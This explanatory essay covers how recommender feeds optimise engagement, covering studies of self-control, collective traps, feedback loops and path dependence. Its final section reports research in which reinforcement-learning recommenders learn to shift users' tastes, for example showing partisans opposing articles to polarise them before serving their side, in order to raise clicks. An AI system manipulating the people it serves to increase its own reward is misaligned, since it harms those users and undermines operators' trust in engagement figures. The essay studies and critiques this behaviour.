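| Clicking on the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Lingering for more than 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The order in the last column is plausible, but this is weak confirmation because Milli and colleagues chose this version for its plausible results after two others had failed. They also had to assume that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm had value. The figure for replies is the most doubtful. Their paper opens with a user who replies out of anger as an example of engagement without value, but replies count as strong evidence of value in the model. Angry people may not press "See less often", and the problem can't be detected with this anchor if they don't. Milli and colleagues recommend comparing such estimates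 with users' survey answers, which would be a stronger test.

### Time people would rather not spend

The two-selves model predicts that if people have a reflective self that foresees the impulsive one, some of them will want help restraining it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). The participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which most of the group could not immediately override.

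Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which they would have had no reason to do if their use already matched their wishes.

Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants, chosen in a second random draw, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It stayed 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the next three, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a reduction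 of 31%. The limits themselves removed only 22 of those minutes, and the rest of the estimate comes from how the model represents habits building up over time.

The excess also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said beforehand that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The participants were not a representative sample, surveys had guided them through setting the limits, and short videos have since taken over much of social media. The experiment also didn't change how posts were ranked, so it can't show how many of the 48 minutes were due to a feed that maximises engagement and how many people would have spent scrolling through posts in order of time.

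People can use something too much and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in lost welfare, and they cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. In the model, most visits would still benefit the user, though less than they could.

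### Staying because others stay

Even a user with perfect self-control may be on a platform that she wishes did not exist. Suppose a student would want $30 to leave Instagram while her classmates stayed, because she would miss the invitations and jokes. She might also pay $5 for everyone to leave. Part of the $30 compensates her for being left out, which would not happen if nobody used Instagram. An economist who asks only about the $30 will therefore wrongly conclude that Instagram makes her better off.

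In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured the welfare effects of TikTok and Instagram through experiments that gave college students a financial incentive to answer truthfully. Welfare was positive by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but negative once they included the harm to people who stay off the platform. They call this a product market trap, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist.

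The finding exposes a weakness in counting visitors, which otherwise looks like a better signal than session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator should track both, since long sessions with falling numbers of visitors are a sign of moreish content. But the reflective self compares a visit with W, the value of doing something else, and W falls when all one's friends are online. Visits can therefore rise because the alternative has got worse. The student wants her classmates to leave too and is not trying to restrain herself, so a time limit does not help her.

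College students may be unusually sensitive to being left out, and the result for two platforms may not apply to others. The result also concerns whether a platform should exist, not how it should rank posts. A student who wants Instagram gone may still prefer one feed to another while it exists, and her clicks may be decent evidence of which one she prefers.

### When engagement is a good guide

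Operators have good reasons to keep using engagement. The data is plentiful and cheap to collect, and it is fairly hard to fake, at least when the action takes time. Publishers learned early that misleading headlines earn clicks, and Stray and colleagues recount that Yahoo and Facebook responded by also counting how long people stayed on a page. People can answer a survey carelessly with no effort, but they have to give up twenty minutes to register twenty minutes of viewing. Faking that for a million users would require a million convincing accounts.

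This protects the operator against cheats, but not against users' own impulses. Someone who can't stop watching still produces genuine viewing time. Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

Engagement also often matches what users want, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it must come close when none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable per item. Take W as 1 again, and suppose p never exceeds 0.05 and v always lies within 0.05 of 2. If users view nine items on average in the feed that is best for them, their benefit is roughly nine, and choosing the feed with the longest sessions instead reduces it by at most about one. Salad meets these conditions better than potato chips, and a series of lectures probably meets them better than celebrity gossip.

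According to Stray and colleagues, recommenders cause fewer problems where users make more of the decisions or state their intent more clearly, as they do in search engines and online shops. Showing users more options is different from giving them more control, because it can also add temptations. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of tempting a user's impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one on a page of five will.

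An operator can test whether the conditions hold by asking people after a visit how worthwhile it was. On the original feed in the earlier example, and on the one that stays interesting for longer, the average benefit rises with the length of the visit. On the feed that is harder to leave, the average benefit is 1 regardless of the visit's length. The operator could therefore use the survey to distinguish the two feeds with nine-item sessions, which is impossible from session lengths alone. Suggesting breaks is another test, because a user who is still interested will scroll past the suggestion, while a user who stays only out of impulse gets a chance to leave.

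Allcott and colleagues propose a similar distinction for features such as autoplay. Some features make people want to allow themselves more time on the platform in future, and others make them want to restrict it, although both kinds increase viewing time today. Neither this distinction nor the survey would reveal a collective trap. A student who would like TikTok to disappear could still truthfully report that she enjoyed tonight's long visit more than yesterday's short one.

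## How feedback between users and the ranking changes what the system does

A ranking model can start out wrong about what users want. It then trains on clicks that its own ranking helped to produce, so the error can grow or shrink. This cycle, in which the ranking affects behaviour and the behaviour trains the ranking, is called a feedback loop. Unlike the torpedo's negative feedback, positive feedback enlarges a deviation with each round. Through it, a slight excess of provocative posts can grow to fill most of the feed without anyone intending it.

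### A toy model of retraining

Suppose provocative posts fill a tenth of a feed's slots. The odds of finding one in any given slot are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. (If the share is p, the odds o are p/(1 − p).) Posts near the top of the screen collect extra clicks, and a model that counts these as a sign of interest will rank similar posts higher next time. Suppose that each retraining multiplies the odds by 1.2 for this reason:

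new odds = 1.2 × old odds

The share of provocative posts rises from 10% to about 12% after one retraining, which few people would notice. It reaches 41% after ten retrainings, 81% after twenty and 96% after thirty. The starting share affects only the timing, so a feed that starts at 1% follows the same path about 13 retrainings later. If the factor were 0.9, provocative posts would gradually disappear from any starting point.

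Exposure may also respond more than proportionally. People who see many provocative posts may start replying in the same tone, for example, which makes each of those posts more engaging. Squaring the odds is a simple way to represent this:

new odds = 1.2 × (old odds)²

The odds now stay constant only if o = 1.2 × o², which gives o = 1/1.2, a share of about 45.5%. Provocative posts die out if their share is below this threshold and take over if it is above.

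| Retrainings | Feed that starts at 45% | Feed that starts at 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 43.6% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 99.6% |

The two feeds can have the same code and equally quarrelsome users. A heated news story in the launch week could explain the one-point difference between them. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on early events that may have been accidental. It leads to lock-in because reversing the outcome takes a larger change after every round. Lowering the 46% feed's share by one percentage point at the start would have caused it to fall to zero. After six retrainings, the operator would have to cut the share from 77% to below 45.5%.

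Either result can occur without anyone choosing it. The engineers wrote a rule for retraining, and the users clicked on some of what they saw. Once provocative posts have taken over, they meet the criterion for an effective objective, since their share of the feed would soon recover if it were cut from 99% to 60%. But the same code drives them out of the other feed, so an outsider who read only the code couldn't predict which result would occur.

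If exposure responds less than proportionally, accidents in the launch week eventually stop mattering. For example, if the new odds are 1.2 times the square root of the old ones, feeds that start at 1% and at 99% both settle at 59%, though users may still dislike that share.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Path dependence is hard to demonstrate on a real platform because researchers can observe only one history of it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts addressed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by building a music website, MusicLab, that ran several histories in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

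The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent condition. In the first run, visitors to the worlds saw the songs in random order. In the second, the site used a very simple ranking algorithm that sorted the songs by downloads.

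Sorting had a large effect on what people tried. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the unsorted worlds and almost a 50% chance in the sorted ones. Downloads were also more unequal in the sorted worlds. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that all songs do equally well and 1 is maximum inequality, the sorted worlds scored between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.28 to 0.42 in the unsorted worlds and 0.19 in the independent condition of the sorted experiment.

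A song's success also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, although the worlds had the same songs and interchangeable visitors. Sorting increased this unpredictability by about 50%, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. No amount of information about the songs or visitors could have removed the differences between worlds.

Chance did not fully determine a song's success, however. If a song's popularity in the independent condition measures its quality, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though almost any result was possible for the rest. Quality and success went together on average, so Lerman, who treats feedback loops as one of the causes of functional misalignment, goes too far in describing quality in MusicLab as a poor predictor of popularity.

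Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international visitors. Inequality was about the same, but the results seem to have been less unpredictable. They suspect this was because people in the worlds listened to 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, so fewer good songs went unnoticed. Users of a feed with thousands of candidates can't sample nearly as large a proportion.

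### When popularity corrects itself

MusicLab also provides evidence against lock-in. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that people follow the crowd, but usually not closely enough for an inferior option to stay the most popular. An inferior option can lock in only if the share of people who choose it next is at least as large as the share who chose it before, which is another form of the toy model's threshold.

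Suppose only 15% of people would choose song A over song B on their own, but 95% of the early visitors happened to choose A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% of it will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, later visitors will see that 75% of people chose A, and only 45% of these later visitors will choose it, so A loses its lead even though the crowd influences everyone.

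Van de Rijt finds the same pattern in a reanalysis of six sets of experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. After hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer, they repeated it 37% of the time. If one other person had answered correctly, the figure fell to 9%, so such errors could not persist as more people answered in turn.

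In one of the experiments, on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, van de Rijt and colleagues donated to randomly chosen projects that had no donations. Projects given four donations attracted about eight times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one. The researchers found no difference in how many projects reached their funding goals. On the review site Epinions, four initial positive ratings led to no more later positive ratings than one did.

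In 15 of MusicLab's 16 worlds, the ranking by downloads was closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Sorting slowed this correction. In the unsorted worlds, the average correlation in van de Rijt's figures rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the maximum possible with so few downloads (0.79). In the sorted worlds, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still well short of their maximum of 0.75. The exception was a sorted world where a song that did only moderately well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that led in every other world.

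*Leading the Herd astray*, a 2008 MusicLab follow-up, tested correction more severely. After a start-up period, Salganik and Watts inverted the counts in two worlds so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular, and so on down the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt points out that the better songs kept catching up. Among the later half of visitors, the song moved from first place to last was already getting more downloads than the song that replaced it, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

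Those experiments ended before the correction was complete, so van de Rijt ran a longer one on Mechanical Turk, with seven choices between pairs of pictures, songs or texts. The option that most people preferred when choosing alone started behind but won every time.

Van de Rijt's argument is a serious objection to the idea that popularity alone keeps bad content on top. It has less force against a feed, because it covers only cases where people can still reach the unpopular options. MusicLab visitors could scroll to the end of 48 songs, but feed users have no such chance to reach a post that the software ranks 400th, so those who would have preferred it can't start to correct its rank.

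### Training on the system's own output

A feedback loop can form even if users never see what others choose and their tastes never change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item at every step, and ten new items arrived each time. Users knew almost exactly how much they would enjoy an item, but its position also influenced their choices. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if she expected to like it more than six times as much.

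Someone who likes gardening videos and mildly enjoys jazz may choose a jazz video because it is ranked first. If the software treats that choice as a full measure of her taste, it will recommend more jazz to her and to people who resemble her. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding.

They compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap for the same users under an ideal recommender that knew their tastes. When the software trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing, but users did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. Every method except random recommendation had this effect. In general, users whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours' lost the most enjoyment.

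An operator could easily miss the problem. Engineers often test a new model by how well it predicts choices held back from the training data. But the old ranking influenced those choices too, so the test favours models that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues tried reweighting the recorded choices to correct for this, and their preliminary results showed less overlap and more enjoyment.

*Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, by Burghardt and Lerman (2021), shows that MusicLab's unpredictability can also arise in personalised recommendations. Their simulation had 4,000 users and 200 items, and the software began with data on 800 of the 800,000 possible user-item pairs. At each step it recommended one item to each user, recorded whether the user chose it, and retrained. When it always recommended the item it predicted the user was most likely to choose, the same item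 could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. The software collected data mostly on items it already rated highly, so retraining was slow to correct its errors about the others.

Burghardt and Lerman then had the software sometimes recommend a random item. Its predictions became much more accurate, and popularity varied less from run to run. Users even chose more of what it recommended, because the better predictions more than made up for the random items. The simulation left out many factors, such as differences in how active users are, and a random item on a real platform might be harmful.

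### When exposure changes what people like

Accurate predictions are less of a remedy if exposure changes users' tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied a user whose interest in an item can rise when she clicks on it and fall when she sees it without clicking. They call her interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started, towards obsession or aversion.

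Suppose a user's interest is a number, with zero meaning a 50% chance of a click. Each showing raises the number by 0.01 if she clicks and lowers it by 0.01 if she doesn't. At an interest of 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per showing. At −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Her interest therefore tends to keep rising if it is above zero and keep falling if it is below, although it can cross zero by chance early on.

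Jiang and colleagues prove that interest will eventually pass every limit and stay beyond it if steps have a maximum size and, once interest is strong enough in either direction, the average step moves it further in that direction by at least some fixed amount. They also define a weaker kind of degeneracy, in which interest passes every limit at some time but may return afterwards. This weaker condition is much easier to satisfy and much less alarming.

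The recommender affects how fast users' interests become extreme. In simulations where the software recommended five items at a time, this happened faster when the software had exact data on the user's current interests than when it had to estimate them from clicks. It happened faster still when the software selected the items whose appeal grew most with exposure. Random recommendations also led to extreme interests, but slowly.

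This complicates Burghardt and Lerman's case for random recommendations. Such recommendations help the software identify what users like if tastes are fixed, but if tastes respond to exposure, they may also help it find the items that can most easily become obsessions. Jiang and colleagues observed that adding randomness to an otherwise perfect recommender could speed up the process for this reason.

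Jiang and colleagues' proof assumes that interest keeps reinforcing itself. But people often get bored, and someone who has heard a song 500 times may never want to hear it again. They acknowledge that how real interests change is usually unknown. The model also considers one user at a time, so it omits the influence of friends, who could reverse or amplify changes in that user's interests.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) presents a similar model of opinions using control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep machines on course. An opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r moves it part of the way towards r:

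new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

The software recommends content with r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else, so two people who start almost in agreement can end up near opposite extremes. If α is 0.1, a person who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.94 after twenty, while a person who starts at 0.49 falls to 0.17 and then 0.06.

The extremes come from the rule for choosing r. If the software recommended content that matched each person's opinion exactly, r would equal x and the opinion would never move. Personalisation doesn't polarise people in this model unless the content is more extreme than they are. De Pasquale and colleagues also assume that people engage most with what they agree with, though they note that real people may engage with posts because the posts offend them.

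The software in these models only responds to users' current interests. It has no reward for changing them, which would create a further problem.

### When people leave

The makeup of a platform's users can change even if no individual does. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. At each step, members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 50% for the larger group. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current size, because people tend to join platforms where they find others like themselves.

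On average, the smaller group's share falls from 49.5% to 26% after ten steps and 11% after twenty. This is close to the proportional version of the toy model, since the larger group's odds grow by about 11% per step. The change comes from the difference in how well the platform serves the two groups, and the initial difference of ten people hardly matters.

Meanwhile, the operator's figures would improve. The proportion of users who receive a recommendation would rise from 45% to 49% because the people the platform served badly had left. Scores on a satisfaction survey of current users could rise for the same reason. To detect the loss, the operator would have to ask people who had left.

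Creators can leave too. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, 200 users prefer one creator and ten prefer another, and the software shows each user their favourite. The minority's creator gets less than 5% of the exposure, too little to make the work worthwhile, and stops posting. The value of the ten users' best option then drops from 0.9 to 0.2, even though the software always recommended the best option available at the time.

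### Ways to damp a loop

The toy model shows roughly how much randomness it takes to hold back a loop. In the version where each retraining multiplies the odds by 1.2, if provocative posts make up a tenth of the stock and the software fills one slot in ten at random, their share of slots levels off at about 51% instead of approaching 100%. With one slot in five filled at random, it levels off at about 24%, which is still more than twice their share of the stock. The first tenth of random slots lowers the share more than the second does.

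Randomness has a smaller effect in the opinion model. If a fifth of recommendations are random, people who stay on their own side of 0.5 end up near 0.9 or 0.1 on average instead of 1 or 0. De Pasquale and colleagues also find that engagement falls as randomness increases, because they assume people engage with what they agree with. Burghardt and Lerman found the opposite, because their software needed the random items to learn what people liked.

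New content can help even without randomness. If interest in an item grows only when people see it repeatedly, the software can limit that growth by capping how often it shows each item. Jiang and colleagues show that this requires the stock of items to grow at least in proportion to the number of recommendations, since otherwise some items must be shown again and again. Social media platforms get new posts all the time, but the benefit depends on what counts as an item. The software counts a thousand new videos about the same diet as separate items, but a viewer may experience them as the same item repeated.

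When users' tastes are fixed, exposure can't create new interests. But Chaney and colleagues' simulation shows that the software can still count choices caused by its own recommendations as evidence of demand.

An operator can use a method from control theory to correct the ranking. The operator sets a minimum share of exposure for some type of content, and the software raises that content's scores in proportion to how far it has fallen behind. Suppose the target is 10% of a week's exposure for local news. If local news has had only 6% by the middle of the week, it gets twice the boost it would get at 8%, and the boost disappears when it catches up. The software can hold the extra local news for people who want it instead of showing it to everybody at once. Someone still has to choose the target, and a minimum for every producer would promote posts that nobody wants.

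### Evidence from working platforms

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, which show what follows from their assumptions but not how strong the loops are on a real platform. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) came closer to real conditions in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* by starting from real purchases. They took five years of Amazon orders from 2,191 customers, used the first six months to set up their model, and simulated the next two years with seven recommenders that retrained every month. They also varied how often customers followed the recommendations.

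The more individual customers followed the recommendations, the more varied their purchases became. For most recommenders, though, purchases across the whole shop became more concentrated. Both can happen together when customers start buying the same new products. Suppose one customer buys only tea, another only paint and a third only dog food, and all three start spending half their money on vitamins. Each now buys two kinds of product instead of one, but half of all spending goes on vitamins.

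Whether customers became more alike depended on the recommender. When they always followed the suggestions, LightGCN increased the similarity between them by 110%, while NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, reduced it by a third. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that accuracy speeds up runaway interests, because an accurate recommender might lead each person deeper into a different interest. That would narrow individual tastes but keep people different.

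Barlacchi and colleagues say their main result agrees with Lee and Hosanagar's controlled experiments at an online retailer (2018), where recommendations made each customer's purchases more varied but total sales less varied. But they cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to. On politics, they cite one large study that found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on attitudes and another that found chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. Both results can be true, because such chains can exist even if few people follow them or change their minds when they do.

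Earlier field studies also had conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that both the recommended films and the ones people engaged with became less varied over time. A 2015 study of Facebook found that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing political views more than the algorithm did. Several studies of online news found little sign of narrowing. A decline in variety is by itself weak evidence of a feedback loop, because people may settle into their favourite genres even without recommendations.

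These mixed results count against the more dramatic simulations. If each daily retraining multiplied the odds of provocative content by 1.2, such content would fill almost the entire feed within about a month, and researchers could hardly miss that even in a short study. Real loops must be much weaker, or something must limit them.

Weak loops can still matter over longer periods. With daily retraining, a factor of 1.005 would raise the share of provocative posts from 10% to 41% in a year. After a month the share would be 11.4%, and a researcher could easily mistake the difference for noise. But a small change in the first month may not continue at the same rate, since users may get bored or the operator may intervene.

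Most experiments also miss part of the loop. If researchers change the feed for 1% of users, the ranking model still trains almost entirely on the other 99%. The experiment can show how the new feed affects the people who see it, but not what the model would learn if everyone did. MusicLab avoided this problem by keeping its worlds separate. An operator could do something similar by dividing its users into large groups with few ties between them and training a separate model on each group's data for a year. If the groups' feeds drifted apart by more than chance would explain, the operator would have direct evidence of path dependence. If they drifted in the same direction, the operator would need another group with a fixed ranking model to distinguish the effect of retraining from a general change in users' tastes.

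## When a learning system gains by changing its users

The loops described so far change users by accident, because the software isn't rewarded for changing them. Engineers create such a reward if they train the software on long-run engagement. If a change in taste makes a user click more later, it raises the software's score, so training favours recommendations that cause such changes, even if nobody at the company wants users to change.

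### Losing clicks today to gain more tomorrow

The usual method for training on long-run results is reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) names Facebook among the large platforms that have begun to use the method.

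Suppose Maya opens a feed on two evenings and each time sees either ten woodworking videos or ten political rants. At first she clicks on 50% of woodworking videos and 30% of rants. An evening of woodworking videos leaves her tastes unchanged. An evening of rants draws her into political arguments, and from then on she clicks on 90% of rants and only 40% of woodworking videos.

| Policy | First evening | Second evening | Total clicks |
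|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Woodworking, 5 clicks | Woodworking, 5 clicks | 10 |
| Far-sighted | Rants, 3 clicks | Rants, 9 clicks | 12 |

The short-sighted policy serves the taste Maya already has. The far-sighted one loses two clicks on the first evening and gains four on the second. Engineers usually give later rewards less weight, and if a click on the second evening counts for less than half a click on the first, woodworking again has the higher total.

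The software can find the second policy without representing Maya's tastes. At some point it shows rants to people who prefer woodworking, perhaps at random, and those people click more the next day. Reinforcement learning credits the extra clicks to the earlier rants, so the software shows more rants to people with similar histories.

If Maya had liked rants slightly better from the start, a short-sighted policy would also have shown them to her, and changed her just as much. To separate the two cases, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the actual policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later tastes. If the actual policy ever recommends something different in the same situation, the software is exploiting what they call user tampering. If Maya's tastes couldn't change, she would click on three rants each evening if shown rants, for a total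 of six clicks against ten for woodworking. The software would then never show her rants, so showing them on the first evening is tampering.

They also explain why engineers can't easily design the incentive away. Two students, Alice and Bob, might have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Her interest, which the records don't contain, affects her next click, and what she reads affects her interest. A recommendation can therefore affect the software's reward by changing her interest. Engineers could prevent this by hiding users' responses from the software, but then it would have nothing to learn from.

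### When short-sighted software acts as if it planned ahead

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of this problem in 2019. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied it experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They start from a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving some of them away. The researchers regard making users easier to predict as cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it.

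Their main finding is that training software to consider only the present reward may not prevent this. They tested learners on a simple game in which cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learning algorithms almost never did. They then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this technique, the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on its current reward. The technique compared learners by their reward in the latest round, which was higher for those that had cooperated in the round before, so it tended to copy learners that cooperated.

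A company could have the same problem without this technique. If its engineers try several short-sighted rankings for a month and keep the one with the most clicks in the final week, they may select a ranking that has changed users in a profitable way.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article raised the user's interest in similar articles, and how often each type of user visited depended on how much they liked the top story. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster as well, and typically ended up as a single type. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate learners changed users less than ordinary training did, so a test on a weak model could miss the problem.

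As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its users, the next learner would get the benefit. This worked well in the simple games but not on the simulated news site.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans had a reinforcement learner make 30 recommendations to each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. For each recommendation, it chose an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the other side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles. They took this effect from field studies of social media and greatly simplified it.

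With left-wing users, the learner spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending left-wing and centrist articles to find out their politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It then showed them mainly left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't react to articles from either side in this way, and the learner simply recommended what they liked.

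The gain can be large. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If his tastes stayed the same, 30 left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. If showing him eight right-wing articles first raised his chance of clicking on a left-wing one to 75%, the simulation's maximum, those eight and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would produce an average of 0.8 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks.

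However, a much cruder policy got about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that software may learn to tamper even when other policies would get similar rewards. But about a third of those random articles came from the opposing side, so the crude policy probably polarised users too, by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an operator could avoid polarisation without losing reward.

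A system can also gain from users who are hard to satisfy. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a society of cooperators and cheats in which people asked the recommender for a new contact only when a current one cheated them, so a society full of cheats generated the most requests. Recommenders trained to maximise requests generally left few cooperators, although in one setting about half the population still cooperated at the end.

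Carvalho then let people switch recommenders by copying more successful neighbours. The share of people using a recommender that suggested only cooperators grew from 10% to more than half, against a rival that stood in for the engagement maximiser. But that rival recommended people at random and had not learned to keep its users dissatisfied, so the result is only weak evidence about whether competition would protect people from a system that had learned to do so.

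### Putting a price on changing people

The incentive comes from counting later clicks, so a system that counts only immediate ones has no reason to manipulate users slowly. But ignoring later clicks can also encourage clickbait, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Clickbait gets a click today and makes people trust the feed less tomorrow. A system with a short horizon doesn't account for that loss of trust, whereas one with a longer horizon learns to avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

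Another remedy is to keep optimizing over a long horizon but penalize the system for shifting users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They first trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. An operator could use such a forecast before deploying the system.

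The researchers then expanded the reward to include engagement under users' current tastes, how well the same items would have suited the tastes users started with, and how well they would have suited the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives average scores on all three measures for recommenders trained and evaluated directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Their initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
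|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted system had the highest engagement, but users got nothing from it, judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted system also pulled their tastes towards the same point, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented this change but reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by 30%, which would matter to an operator that sells advertising.

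The high scores in the last row are partly circular, because the researchers trained the system on the same measures they used to judge it. They also designed the simulation so that a system would gain by changing its users. The predictive model, which learned only from recorded choices, still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, which is a more useful result for operators. But it overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised system trained in its own simulation, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An operator relying on such a forecast could seriously underestimate how much a system would change people.

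None of these experiments involved real users. They show that the incentive exists and that common algorithms can learn to act on it. How often this happens on working platforms is unknown. To find out, operators would need to compare users' later tastes under short-sighted and far-sighted policies.

### Which taste is the real one?

Penalizing a system for changing people requires a baseline that describes what they would have been like without it. People's tastes change without any recommender, and sometimes changing them is the purpose of a service. Someone who takes a language course, for example, may hope to enjoy novels that bore her now.

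How we rate Maya's two evenings depends heavily on whose judgment we use. In the table, each post's value is her chance of clicking on it, given the taste used to judge it.

| Whose taste counts | Woodworking on both evenings | Rants on both evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's initial taste | 10 | 6 |
| Her taste at the time | 10 | 12 |
| Her taste at the end | 10 | 18 |

The policy that changed Maya scores better on two of the three measures. Its advantage is largest on the last, because that measure uses her tastes after the change to judge the change itself. Using her initial taste instead protects her from this, but a feed that always followed it would keep showing her woodworking even if a local election later got her interested in politics. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper calls this lock-in.

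Relying on initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change people. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves only his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

The 2022 experiments used random recommendations to approximate natural change, but a random feed can itself change users. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, it slowly made interests extreme. Newest-first order favours whoever posts most often. Without any feed, one person might watch television and another might go to a football club. A language course should improve on natural change, so even a perfect record of that change would be the wrong standard for it.

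Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules in a 2024 paper and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most protective rule requires that the person, before and after any change, would find the system at least as good as no system. It rules out the rants for Maya if the alternative is woodworking, because she initially prefers woodworking. But it can also forbid good influence, such as piano lessons that a pupil hates at first and is later glad of.

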